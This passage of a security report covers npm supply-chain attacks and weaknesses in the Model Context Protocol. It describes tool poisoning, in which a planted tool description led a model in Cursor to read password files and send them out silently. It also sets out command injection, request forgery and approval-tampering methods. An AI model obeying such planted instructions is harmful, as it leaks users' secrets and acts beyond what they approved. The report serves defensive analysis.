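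A seven-day limit on tokens helps contain a worm by reducing how many developers have a valid token at any moment. It doesn't protect those who have one, because a worm can use a stolen token within minutes. Suppose each infected maintainer would pass the worm to two others if tokens never expired. If maintainers create a seven-day token once a month, only about a quarter of them have a working token at any moment. Each infection then causes about 0.5 new infections on average, and the outbreak dies out. If maintainers use 90-day tokens and renew them on time, the worm spreads as if tokens never expired.

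In trusted publishing, the maintainer tells npm which GitHub project and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed proof of identity, and npm exchanges the proof for a credential that expires within minutes. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. GitHub (2025) said at npm's launch that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but attackers disproved this less than ten months later.

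### Attacks through build systems

Attacks on build systems predate all of these defences. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, state-backed attackers reached US federal agencies through a software company's updates. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) attributes the breach partly to poor isolation in build systems. In March 2025, someone altered tj-actions/changed-files, a ready-made step that tells a workflow which files have changed, so that it copied secrets from the memory of the machine running the workflow. That was four months before npm offered trusted publishing and six months before Shai-Hulud.

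In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a badly configured workflow in the GitHub project of Trivy, the scanner for known flaws mentioned in the first section, and stole a credential. According to Risk Ledger, Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced the credential, but not all at once, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used that access to change 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via the Trivy and LiteLLM* explains that projects requesting a familiar version then received malicious code, while the release information showed no visible change.

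Hartman and Johnson, writing for the SANS Institute, estimate that thousands of build systems ran the altered scanner, which stole their credentials. Scanners are useful targets because companies run them automatically and often give them access to the rest of the build. Within days, the attack had spread to npm, Docker Hub, add-ons from the security company Checkmarx, and LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting to AI models. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* told affected organisations to treat every secret the software could access as stolen.

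On 11 May, TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a popular family of packages for building websites. The project had two-factor login on all its maintainers' accounts and used trusted publishing, according to Endor Labs. The attack had three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change from their own copy of the project. This started a workflow that could write to the project's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time, and they planted malicious code there.
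2. Eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change. The genuine release workflow started and loaded the planted files.
3. The code took the workflow's proof of identity from the machine's memory and exchanged it for npm publishing credentials.

The attack produced 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, carrying a worm that spread to more than 160 packages. Each TanStack version had a valid provenance record, a signed statement of where and how it was built. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes the project as saying that "No npm tokens were stolen". This is true of stored tokens, but the attackers stole a short-lived credential and used it before it expired. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected, but Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had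 tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

A simpler abuse of trusted publishing followed on 9 September. Someone with access to a maintainer's GitHub account rewrote the release workflow of a small MCP package and published a version containing malware called GHAPPIER. That version remained the latest for about 36 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that investigators at the security company CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, only authorised actions "taken with a stolen key". Anyone who could change the project's main code could also publish the package.

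Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Npm identified a trusted project by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the project, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before the fix.

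### How much displacement can explain

After the TanStack attack, InfoQ (2026) reported that security researchers increasingly see the build pipeline as the main target in software development. The table shows how attackers got into npm projects and what they then used to publish malicious versions.

| Attack | Way in | Used to publish | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Phishing | Password and one-time code | 20 |
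| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Maintainers' accounts | Stolen npm tokens | 195 to over 500 |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Build workflows, at least in part | Stolen npm tokens | 796 |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Build workflow | Short-lived credential from trusted publishing | Over 160 |
| GHAPPIER, September 2026 | Maintainer's GitHub access | Trusted publishing | 1 |

All four tests for displacement require that attacks on the hardened layer fell first. There is no sign that this happened after the 2022 login rule, although the sequence of events looks like displacement. More than three years after the rule began, GitHub described a surge in account takeovers on npm and other registries.

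SolarWinds and tj-actions came before the token limits and npm's trusted publishing, so those measures cannot explain the start of the trend. The timing of the PostHog attack fits better, since it came after GitHub had announced its plan but about two weeks before npm was due to cancel its oldest type of token. Breached.Company suggests that the attackers wanted one last big strike before that deadline, though the date could just as easily be a coincidence. If the suggestion is right, they did the opposite of the email criminals who gave up macros months before Microsoft's block arrived.

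In both the PostHog and TanStack attacks, a workflow ran code from a stranger's proposed change. PostHog's workflows had npm publishing credentials for the attacker to steal. TanStack had no stored token, so the attackers waited for a release and took a credential that lasted minutes. Trusted publishing therefore changed the last step of the attack but not how the attackers got in. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes TanStack as the first wave that didn't begin with a stolen credential, but the PostHog attack didn't begin with one either.

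The worms all collected credentials, whereas the September phishers tried to steal cryptocurrency. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the TanStack attack and was behind the one on Trivy. It was already exploiting build systems in March 2026, so its choice of TanStack in May isn't evidence that trusted publishing drove it to attack build systems. Similar malware also doesn't prove that the same people were responsible. Copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub the day after the TanStack attack, and anyone could have used it since then.

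Absolute numbers don't help much either. Endor Labs counted five waves of this malware family in eight months, a high rate, but the May wave infected far fewer packages than the November one. The number of packages mostly reflects how far a worm spread before someone stopped it, and one break-in can account for hundreds. A fair test would need yearly counts of break-ins, grouped by how the attackers got in and starting before 2022.

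Two other explanations are at least as convincing as displacement. The first is that build systems hold cloud keys and other secrets that a registry password doesn't give access to, so they would have attracted attackers even if maintainers' accounts had stayed easy to steal. The second is that attackers learned from published work. A researcher described the cache weakness in May 2024, and Corgea's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* reports that the TanStack malware copied the memory-reading code from the tj-actions attack word for word. Others had therefore already done most of the up-front work that deters attackers in the work-averse attacker model.

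Displacement can explain why attackers began stealing short-lived credentials during a release, and it may explain some of their interest in the workflows of well-protected projects since late 2025. It can't explain why they started attacking build systems. Displacement should play a larger part as more projects give up stored tokens, because a worm on a developer's laptop will find fewer credentials it can use to publish packages.

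### Closing several routes at once

In 2026, GitHub began hardening the build system as well as the registry. In June, it stopped untrusted workflows from changing the shared cache and, by default, stopped the most commonly abused workflow types from downloading strangers' code. Together, these changes block the first step of the TanStack attack. GitHub also began making important npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives a phishing victim time to react. Since May, maintainers have been able to turn on staged publishing, which holds each new version until a person approves it with a second factor (GitHub).

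Other changes protect the people who install packages, regardless of how the attackers got in. Version 12 of npm turns off install scripts by default. This would have hindered Shai-Hulud but not GHAPPIER, which ran only when someone started the program. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits until a new version is at least three days old, except for security fixes. PostHog's malicious packages were up for about five hours and GHAPPIER's for about 36 minutes. The delay would have protected Dependabot users from both, but it works only if someone else finds the malware before the delay ends.

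About a week after GitHub published its list of these changes, attackers used one compromised GitHub account to spread credential-stealing malware to hundreds of packages (Underhill, 2026, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*). Staged publishing is meant to stop this kind of spread, but it is optional, so a worm can still move through any project that hasn't turned it on.

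## Agent tool protocols: flaws in servers, clients and developer tools

In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools such as databases and search engines. Before that, developers had to write separate connecting code for each application and each tool. Most earlier cases of possible displacement lack figures from before the first defences, but MCP is new enough that researchers can still collect them.

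### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Anthropic's Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that gives the host access to a tool or data source. Inside the host, a component called a client handles the connection, usually with one client for each server (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*). Many people call the whole application a client.

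A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it with a command from a settings file, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client reaches it over the web. The first MCP servers were local. Remote ones came later and are easier to maintain because many users can share one copy, according to JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025).

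Suppose an employee of a small shop asks an AI application which orders customers returned last week, and the shop has an MCP server for its order database. The call goes through six steps, each of which relies on someone's trust:

1. When the application starts, its client asks the server which tools it offers. The server replies with each tool's name, description and parameters, and the host adds this text to the AI model's input. The host trusts the server to describe its tools honestly.
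2. The employee types the question. The model reads it along with the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the parameters, in this case last week's dates. The employee trusts the model to ignore any instructions hidden in the descriptions.
3. The host may show the employee the planned call and ask for approval. This helps only if the employee reads it carefully.
4. The client sends the call. The server needs to know that the sender is allowed to see the orders, and the client needs to know that it has reached the right server.
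5. The server searches the database using its own password. It trusts the model to have supplied harmless parameters.
6. The server returns the orders, and the host adds them to the model's input. If a customer typed an instruction into the comments on an order, the model now reads that too.

Tool poisoning means hiding an instruction to the model in a tool's description or output, which could happen at steps 1 and 6. It is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as an instruction.

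MCP doesn't require the approval at step 3. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2 percent make the user approve a tool call before it runs. In most of the others, the model can use any tool that is switched on. About 91 percent keep some record of what the tools did, which helps investigators after an attack but doesn't stop one.

### Missing logins and command injection in servers

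Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, recorded all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of them for eight kinds of flaw. Because such scanners raise many false alarms, Kraishan checked 42 findings of each kind by hand and scaled down the totals based on the results. The scanner found no tool poisoning, so the table shows only the other seven kinds.

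| Flaw | Servers flagged | Findings that were real | Estimated share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a proper login | 1,373 | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed version | 425 | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked requests to other addresses | 191 | 71% | 0.95% |
| Passing on a user's login token | 98 | 79% | 0.54% |
| Careless storage of secrets | 99 | 38% | 0.26% |
| Excessive permissions | 127 | 24% | 0.21% |
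| Command injection | 152 | 17% | 0.18% |

Missing logins usually come from the settings in common templates. Suppose a developer builds the shop's order server from a template that accepts connections from any network. This may be harmless on a home laptop, but if the shop moves the server to a rented machine without adding a login, anyone who finds its address can request the orders without having to trick an AI model. Kraishan read the code but didn't connect to any running servers, so some flagged servers may be safe behind a company firewall.

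Command injection can occur when a server builds a system command from text it receives. For example, a tool that converts pictures might insert a file name into a command without checking it. An attacker could then supply a file name that contains a second command, and the server would run both. Kraishan checked 42 findings and 7 were real, so about 25 of the 152 flagged servers probably have the flaw.

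In Kraishan's corrected figures, command injection accounts for about 1.5 percent of the MCP flaws and missing logins for more than half. A widely repeated breakdown of MCP's CVEs from early 2026 instead attributes 43 percent to command injection, 20 percent to tooling and 13 percent to login bypass. Those figures have no traceable source, and without a list of the CVEs behind them, readers can't check the classification.

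The two sets of figures may be compatible. Researchers tend to report the flaws they consider most serious, and command injection can give an attacker control of a whole machine. A census also counts careless settings that nobody would report individually. Kraishan's figures are the better guide to the flaws in a typical server, and they have a published method and known error rates.

### Request forgery at Google and JPMorgan

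In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as that of a company's internal payroll system. An MCP server is vulnerable if it accepts a web address from the model and fetches it without checking where it leads.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed this kind of flaw by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws. At least Google's was public before the autumn, since OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) dates its record to 31 July.

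Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects AI applications to databases and web services. The program ran some checks on the text it received but didn't properly control redirects, which are replies that send a request to another address. A request could start at a permitted address and reach an internal one. Google's fix lets owners list allowed and blocked address ranges.

According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents, one that checked addresses against an approved list and one that fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes seem to have introduced the flaw.

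In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code would all make the same mistake. The five fixes match this prediction, but five flawed servers are weak evidence without the number of servers that passed the same checks. Kraishan's estimate of just under 1 percent suggests that the flaw is uncommon, although many servers never fetch outside addresses and so couldn't have it. Still, developers get little help from the protocol, which sets no binding security requirements, according to *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft by the same researcher.

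### The mcp-remote connector and MCP Inspector

At first, many hosts could use only local servers. A program called mcp-remote let them use remote ones too. It runs on the user's machine, where the host treats it as a local server, and passes messages between the host and the remote server.

In July 2025, JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the connector mcp-remote. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. The connector didn't check this address properly, so a malicious server could send text that a Windows computer would run as a command. On Macs and Linux machines, JFrog could start programs but had less control over them.

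Unlike attacks on servers, this one runs from the server to the user, who must first connect to a malicious server or to one whose traffic an attacker controls. The maintainer fixed the flaw promptly, and MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. Cursor, Claude Desktop and others have since added direct connections to remote servers, so fewer people need mcp-remote. These hosts now have to handle untrusted servers themselves, and JFrog warned that similar flaws could appear elsewhere in MCP software.

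MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers, consists of a web page and a helper program that starts the server being tested. Until version 0.14.1, the helper didn't require a login. It was meant to be reachable only from the developer's own computer, but the developer's browser runs on that computer too. If the developer visited a malicious website while Inspector was running, the site could use an old weakness in how browsers handle local addresses to make the helper run a command (CVE-2025-49596).

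The security company Oligo reported a remote code execution flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector on 18 April 2025 and learned that another researcher had already reported it on 26 March (Lumelsky, 2025, *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*). Anthropic's fix, by default, requires a secret token for each session and rejects requests from unapproved websites.

Google fixed a related flaw in its Toolbox differently, adding settings to restrict access but leaving them open by default so that existing installations would keep working, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11624*. Owners who don't change the settings see a warning when the server starts, but the old warning for Office macros showed that warnings are weak protection.

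### Tool poisoning in seven hosts

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven hosts in November 2025. They set up a malicious server with four poisoned tools and made harmless requests. One tool added two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to read files containing passwords, send their contents in an extra parameter, and avoid alarming the user. In Cursor, the model followed these instructions, and the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Some hosts showed the extra parameter in the approval box, but users had to scroll sideways to read it all.

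| Host | Attacks that succeeded | Partly succeeded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Huang and colleagues report attack success rates from 0 percent for Claude Desktop to 100 percent for Cursor. If only full successes count, four other hosts also score 0 percent, including Langflow, which blocked just one attack. If partial successes also count, Claude Desktop's rate is 25 percent, the same as every other host except Cursor and Langflow. Claude Desktop's partial failure involved a tool that secretly logged the user's activity. The tool couldn't start by itself, but the model would run it on request.

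The tests also can't separate the host's defences from the model's. Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but Cursor used its default selection of models, while four of the other hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test with the password files, Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue were safe because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused. Five of the seven hosts didn't check tool descriptions, so the same host might do much better or worse with another model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI blocked the phishing attack because they run in a text window that can't display disguised links.

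An attacker could exploit these differences without moving to another layer. If Cursor's makers blocked poisoned descriptions, the same malicious server might still work against Langflow. Switching targets would require almost no new skill, as when the car thieves switched to older models.

### Changes the registry doesn't record

The public MCP registry lists each server's name, a general description, and the package or web address where the host can find it. It doesn't store the definitions of the servers' tools, and Kraishan found none in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A server's owner can therefore rewrite a tool's description, even to add an instruction to the model, without leaving a trace in the registry.

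Kraishan could still compare the information that the registry does keep, and found that 51.1 percent of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed their general description, packages or web addresses. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a user's check at installation could be out of date within hours.

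The most worrying change affected 370 servers, which kept their names but moved their web addresses to a different host. Suppose the shop checks and installs a translation server, then the owner sells the project and the buyer points its registry entry at another machine. MCP doesn't warn the shop that its data now goes somewhere else. A spammer used much the same method with WordPress plugins. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a host has a way to distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

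Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious flaw. Kraishan's explanation is that careless developers tend to produce both. A server's popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had almost no correlation with its number of flaws.

Kraishan calculates that obvious tool poisoning affects at most 0.027 percent of the scanned servers, or about four. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Counting only those repositories raises it to about 0.09 percent. The scanner would also miss instructions in disguised wording. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers. Kraishan cautions that differences between such studies may come from their scanners as much as from the servers they examine.

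Getting a poisoned server listed doesn't seem difficult. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test entry from the company's researchers.

### The dispute over starting local servers

In April 2026, OX Security called the way hosts start local servers a critical design flaw in MCP. The official software kits for building MCP programs take a command from the host's settings and run it, whatever it does. This is reasonable when users choose the command for their own computers. But some web applications let visitors add MCP servers, which lets them run commands on someone else's machine.

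OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, when they entered a command where the application expected the details of an MCP server. The command ran even though no server started, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. OX later ran commands on six companies' live services.

OX argued that Anthropic should fix this once, in the official kits. Anthropic could restrict the kits to running commands on an approved list, or only servers declared in advance in a manifest file. This would protect every product built on the kits, without thousands of developers each having to discover and fix the problem. OX's list of ten affected products somewhat supports this argument, since it marked only three as patched.

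Anthropic declined to change the design. It told OX that running a command is an explicit part of how local servers work and "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The makers of LangChain, a popular kit for building AI agents, said that application developers must check the input. According to the project's security policy, as summarised on a Model Context Protocol website, a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run". On this view, the kit can't protect users from a program they have chosen to start.

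ITPro quotes another reply from Anthropic, which said the behaviour wasn't a valid vulnerability because users had to approve the file change. That answers the concern that an AI model might try to alter a code editor's settings. OX itself found that Windsurf was the only editor it could attack without any action by the user. But Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to web applications where a stranger enters the command and the machine's owner never sees an approval request.

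An approved list would also be a weaker defence than OX suggests. Upsonic, one of the products OX lists, already allowed only approved programs, but the researchers got around this by giving an approved program harmful instructions. Many ordinary MCP servers start through npx, a program that downloads and runs packages, so approving npx would allow almost anything to run.

A manifest would have been more useful. If the kits had refused undeclared servers by default, GPT Researcher's developers would have had to switch off a protection before visitors could run their own commands. Some existing products would have stopped working, as some Office documents did when Microsoft blocked macros. But OX has the stronger argument, because a safe default also protects products whose developers never think about the problem. According to Forkast, guidance from American security agencies in May and June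 2026 also listed local start-up and optional logins as structural risks.

OX says the flaw affects up to 200,000 installations, but flyingpenguin reports that OX found 7,374 on the public internet. The 150 million downloads in OX's headline include repeated downloads by the same users and automated systems. OX's list of ten CVEs also gives two different products the same number.

Where developers fix the flaw could affect whether attacks move. If they fix each product separately, an attacker who loses access to one can try the same method on another. Changing the official kits would close many of these routes at once, and Böhme and Moore's model suggests this would leave less room for displacement.

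### Why this isn't displacement yet

Nobody has published a count of attacks on any MCP layer over time, so there is no evidence that attacks fell at one layer and rose at another. The dates don't suggest such a shift either. A researcher reported the Inspector flaw four months after MCP's launch, JFrog disclosed the mcp-remote flaw less than four months after that, and Huang and colleagues found weaknesses in hosts later the same year. The layers were weak from the start, and no major defence at any of them came before these findings.

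The test of attackers and aim fails for a simpler reason: researchers found nearly all of these flaws. They moved from one part of MCP to another because each part gave them something new to study. Their interest also explains the growing number of reports better than displacement does.

In July 2026, a revision of the protocol removed its dependence on lasting sessions and fixed some major older weaknesses, according to Meiri, a researcher at Akamai. Researchers may later be able to test whether the revision displaces any attacks. They would need to count attacks on servers, hosts and developer tools separately, before and after the change.

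Two of the package attacks from the previous section are also confirmed attacks on software connected with MCP:

- **LiteLLM, March 2026:** The attackers behind the Trivy break-in altered this package with stolen credentials, not through the MCP command flaw that OX found in it.
- **GHAPPIER, September 2026:** An attacker misused trusted publishing to put this malware into a small MCP package.

OX's researchers ran commands on live services and planted malicious registry entries as tests, so neither belongs on this list. Both real attacks used methods that already worked against ordinary software packages, so the attackers didn't need to find a flaw in MCP.

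## The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) recounts that MCP's designers originally had one application and one local server in mind. By the summer of 2026, developers were downloading its official libraries more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Companies were also running remote servers for large numbers of users. The revision of July 28, 2026 adapted the protocol to that use. It removed several ways to attack MCP software but gave developers new things to check.

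### Why the maintainers dropped sessions

Under the old protocol, a client and a remote server began with a handshake to exchange the versions and features they supported. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client sent with every later request. Often only the copy of the server that had started the session stored its data. A company running ten copies therefore had to send each user's requests to the copy that had started the session, or give all ten a shared store of sessions.

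The revision removed the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. In the May announcement of the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that companies can now spread requests evenly over their servers with ordinary equipment. In the final announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that developers had asked for better reliability and easier scaling, and presents only the login changes as security hardening.

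### From session identifiers to handles

An attacker who obtained a session identifier could sometimes act as that session's user. Until version 1.27.2, servers built with the official Python library accepted any request with a valid session identifier, even if the sender had logged in as someone else. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. The identifiers were random, so an attacker would normally have had to steal one. GitLab dates the flaw's publication to July 16, twelve days before the revision.

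Servers that use only the new protocol have no session identifiers to steal. They also avoid a flaw listed in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*. The Python library never discarded old sessions, so a client could fill a server's memory by repeatedly opening new ones.

Many tools still need to keep information between calls, and the revision recommends using handles for this. A handle is an identifier that the server gives to the AI model, which includes it in later calls. For example, a tool that opens a web browser might return "browser-abc123", and the model would send that text back when requesting a page. The maintainers say this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

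Pik (2026) worries about that visibility in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, an analysis from the security company Backslash. The old session identifier travelled in a part of the web request that the model never saw, but a handle is part of the conversation, and people paste conversations into support tickets or share them with colleagues. A malicious tool could also give the model the attacker's own handle, so that the model puts the user's data where the attacker can read it.

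A server can block both attacks by recording who created each handle and checking it against the login on every call. Pik also recommends that handles expire. But the protocol treats a handle like any other argument, so developers have to add these checks themselves. The session flaw, by contrast, was fixed in a single library, and upgrading it protected most servers. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869*, only servers where several users shared one login client might have needed a further change.

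The Python flaw shows that the old identifiers often weren't bound to the user, although Pik describes them that way. The old design was easier to fix in one place, but it wasn't necessarily safer before the fix.

### A refund approval under the old and new designs

Suppose the shop's order server has a refund tool. An employee asks the AI application to refund three orders of $40 each, and the server wants a person's approval first. Under the old design, this took three steps:

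1. The client sent the refund call with its session identifier.
2. The server paused the call, kept the order numbers in its memory, and sent the employee a question while the call was still open.
3. The employee approved, the client returned the answer with the session identifier, and the server resumed the call.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a page of the specification, sets out the new sequence:

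1. The client sends the refund call. The server replies with the question and a piece of text called `requestState`, which can hold whatever the server needs in order to continue. The server can then forget the call.
2. The client asks the employee, then sends the whole call again with the answer and an unaltered copy of `requestState`.
3. Any copy of the server reads the text, checks it, and pays the refunds.

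The client now holds the record of a half-finished refund, and a dishonest client could edit it. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives the example of a tool that deletes files. The client changes the step number in the record from 1 to 2 and substitutes a different file. If the server accepts the edited record without checking it, it skips the confirmation and deletes a file nobody agreed to delete.

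The specification therefore requires servers to treat `requestState` as if an attacker had written it. If its contents affect permissions, data access or the program's decisions, the server must protect them against changes. One way is to use an HMAC, a code that the server calculates from the contents and a secret key. Someone without the key can't produce a matching code for altered contents, and the server must reject any contents whose code doesn't match.

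| What an attacker tries | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Guess an identifier | A random session identifier makes success very unlikely | An invented `requestState` fails the HMAC check |
| Use one stolen from the employee | Fails if the server checks who is logged in | Fails if the protected text names the employee and the server checks it |
| Mark the refund as approved | The server's own memory holds the record | The altered text fails the HMAC check |
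| Get approval for three orders, then refund others | The server's own memory holds the order numbers | Fails if the protected text includes a fingerprint of the original call |
| Send the approved call twice | The paused call has already ended | Succeeds unless the server records which approvals it has used |

The specification requires the HMAC or an equivalent here, but only recommends a short expiry time and the checks on the user and the original call. If a developer implements only the requirements, a stolen `requestState` could work from another employee's account.

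Expiry doesn't solve the problem in the last row either, because a program can resend the call a second later, and the shop would then pay $240 instead of $120. Where an approval must work only once, the specification requires the server to enforce this itself. The shop's server therefore has to store something about each refund, although it can still handle harmless requests, such as looking up an order, without storing anything.

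Körbächer warns that a server might let an attacker run code if it turns the text back into live program objects before verifying it. Every copy of the server needs the key, so someone who steals it from one copy could forge approvals for all of them.

Neither design helps much if the attacker controls the client. The client can then answer the question without showing it to the employee, and the server receives what looks like a genuine approval.

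The new design lets more servers ask users for approval. The database company Supabase, whose MCP server already ran without sessions, said in the maintainers' announcement that it couldn't easily ask users questions under the old protocol. It can now ask them to confirm a query that would delete data. A careless developer might implement such an approval badly, but the alternative for those users is no approval at all.

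### Prompts from servers and stricter logins

Older versions allowed a server to send the client a request at any time, so a malicious server could interrupt the user with a question unrelated to what they were doing. Under the revision, a server can request input only in reply to a client's request to call a tool, read a resource, or fetch a prompt template. It also can't request a kind of input that the client hasn't declared support for.

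A malicious server can still ask misleading questions whenever the model calls one of its tools. It can also reply to every answer with another question, since the protocol sets no limit. Körbächer advises servers to count the rounds and stop, but a malicious server won't follow that advice, so clients need their own limit.

The login changes mostly concern OAuth, a system that gives an application limited access to an account without the user's password. The user approves the request at a login service, which sends the application a one-time code to exchange for an access token. Some attacks confuse the application about which login service it is using, so that it sends the code to the wrong one.

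According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now compare the login service's name with the one they recorded, if the service supplies it. They also can't use one login service's credentials with another. The revision discourages the old way for clients to register themselves automatically, though it still works.

Akamai, which sells protection for websites and applications, also credits the revision with forcing a move to OAuth 2.1, the stricter current version of the system (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, *The New MCP Specification*). But a copy of the Model Context Protocol specification saved two weeks before the release already described protected servers in OAuth 2.1 terms. That copy also made logins optional, and the revision's list of changes doesn't make them compulsory.

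Stricter rules can't help a server that has no login, and missing logins were the most common flaw in Kraishan's August census. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) cites an April scan by the internet-search company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, though some of them may require a login.

### Headers that disagree with the message

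Many companies put a gateway in front of their servers to block forbidden requests and limit traffic. Under the old protocol, a gateway had to read the body of each message to find out which tool the client was calling. The revision requires clients to repeat the tool's name and the type of request in headers, the short labels at the start of a web request. Gateways can now read the headers alone, which is quicker and simpler.

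The drawback is that the header and the body may not match. If the shop's gateway lets an assistant search orders but not refund them, an attacker could put the search tool in the header and the refund tool in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and a server that read only the body would issue the refund. Zavodchik and colleagues predicted this kind of attack before the release.

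The protocol already defends against this attack by requiring servers to reject any request whose headers and body don't match, as MCP Migration Studio's *Every breaking change in the July MCP spec, and how to migrate* (2026) explains. The revision also defines an error message for these rejections. The attack therefore works only against servers that break the rule. But a company can't rely on its gateway alone unless it knows that the servers behind the gateway make this check.

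Developers can also copy a tool's arguments into headers. If they mistakenly include a password or a customer's address, every proxy and logging system that handles the request may record it. New labels also tell shared caches whether they may keep a response. If a server mistakenly marks one customer's orders as "public", a cache could show them to another customer.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn about the information that clients attach to their requests. A client might label itself an administrator, and a poorly written server might accept the label. Servers need to take permissions from the verified login instead.

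### MCP Apps and long tasks

MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server display a web page, such as a form or a dashboard, inside the AI application. Its purpose is convenience, so it adds new risks without removing an older one.

An attacker might be able to add a script to a web page without controlling the server. Suppose an attacker types a script into the comments on an order, and the shop's MCP App displays the comments without removing the script. The script runs when an employee opens the page. Like a web skimmer on a checkout page, it could copy what the employee sees or types and send it to the attacker. Zavodchik and colleagues add that it could show a fake request for a password.

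Applications must run these pages in a sandbox. Pik points out that escaping the sandbox in a code editor could expose source code and a command window, but doesn't demonstrate an escape. A page that imitates the editor's login form seems a more likely attack because it doesn't require one. Server developers can remove scripts from stored text, but only the application's developers can make it obvious which parts of the screen come from a server.

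The revision also moved long-running tasks, previously an experimental feature, into an optional extension. A server can start a job and return a task handle, which lets the client check on the job later without having to wait on an open connection. The revision removed the request that listed existing tasks, so an outsider who wants to interfere with someone's task has to know its handle. The server should still check whose task it is. The Python library's experimental version of tasks had failed to check permissions properly, a flaw that SecureLayer7 lists as CVE-2026-52870.

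A client can start a task with very little effort, but the server may have to work on it for an hour. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could start demanding jobs and disconnect, leaving the server to finish them. Limiting each user's tasks would help, but a server without logins can't reliably tell one user from another.

### What Akamai and Backslash were selling

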